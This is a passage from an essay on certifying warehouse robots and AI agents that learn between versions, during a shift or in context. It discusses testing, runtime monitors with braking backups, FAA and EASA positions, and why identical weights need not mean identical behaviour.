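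A theorem could still reduce the testing needed for nightly updates. If it showed that version 42 behaves differently from version 41 only on wet floors, the engineers would not have to repeat their tests on dry ones. They would have to confirm the theorem's assumptions in the actual warehouse, keep a record of the versions and name someone responsible for the result, as they would for any other update.

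The theorem matters much more for a robot that learns during the shift. Engineers have no finished version to test, so they have to rely on a guarantee about the learning process, or on a monitor and a backup controller that keep the robot safe whatever it learns. The FAA plans research on such monitors for learned systems. One of its questions is why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system. The robot's backup would not work as the primary system because it can only brake, and the robot has to make deliveries.

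The claim that missing theory limits deployment is therefore too broad, because the time and cost of testing limit the deployment of agents that learn between versions. The claim is more plausible for agents that learn continuously, although the official reasons for restricting them may understate the role of theory. EASA justifies its ban by the need for controlled changes, but regulators might need less control over each change if they could rely on the learning process. The FAA comes close to saying this when it calls learning systems a research topic because they are so difficult to assure.

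### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

Some agents do not fit this division. A transformer that adapts in context keeps the same weights throughout the shift, so an inspector who compares its files from morning and evening finds no difference, even though its behaviour may have changed after a few long stops. Similarly, the adaptive controller that raises its own steering gain changes its settings but not its program.

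The FAA's definitions don't clearly classify such an agent. It is static in that its designer trained it offline and nobody has altered it since, but it also adapts in the operating environment, which is characteristic of learning AI. Agents built on general-purpose language models raise the same question if they keep notes from earlier tasks and act on them later. EASA has brought large language models into the scope of its AI roadmap, so certifiers may have to decide how to classify such agents.

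Configuration control verifies that a robot has the approved weights, but this protects less than it seems to because the robot's behavior also depends on what it has recently experienced. Two robots with identical weights can behave differently if one has just driven through a wet aisle. To reproduce an accident, investigators would need the robot's recent history as well as its software.

For certification, though, these agents have an advantage over agents that change their weights. Engineers can test how they adapt, for instance with the 300 unannounced leaks in the test hall, and the result stays valid after the robot has adapted, provided its memory starts each shift in the same state as in the tests. Generalisation bounds can also cover these agents, so a certifier who already asks for a bound on performance with new data could ask that the new data include a leak halfway through the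 shift.
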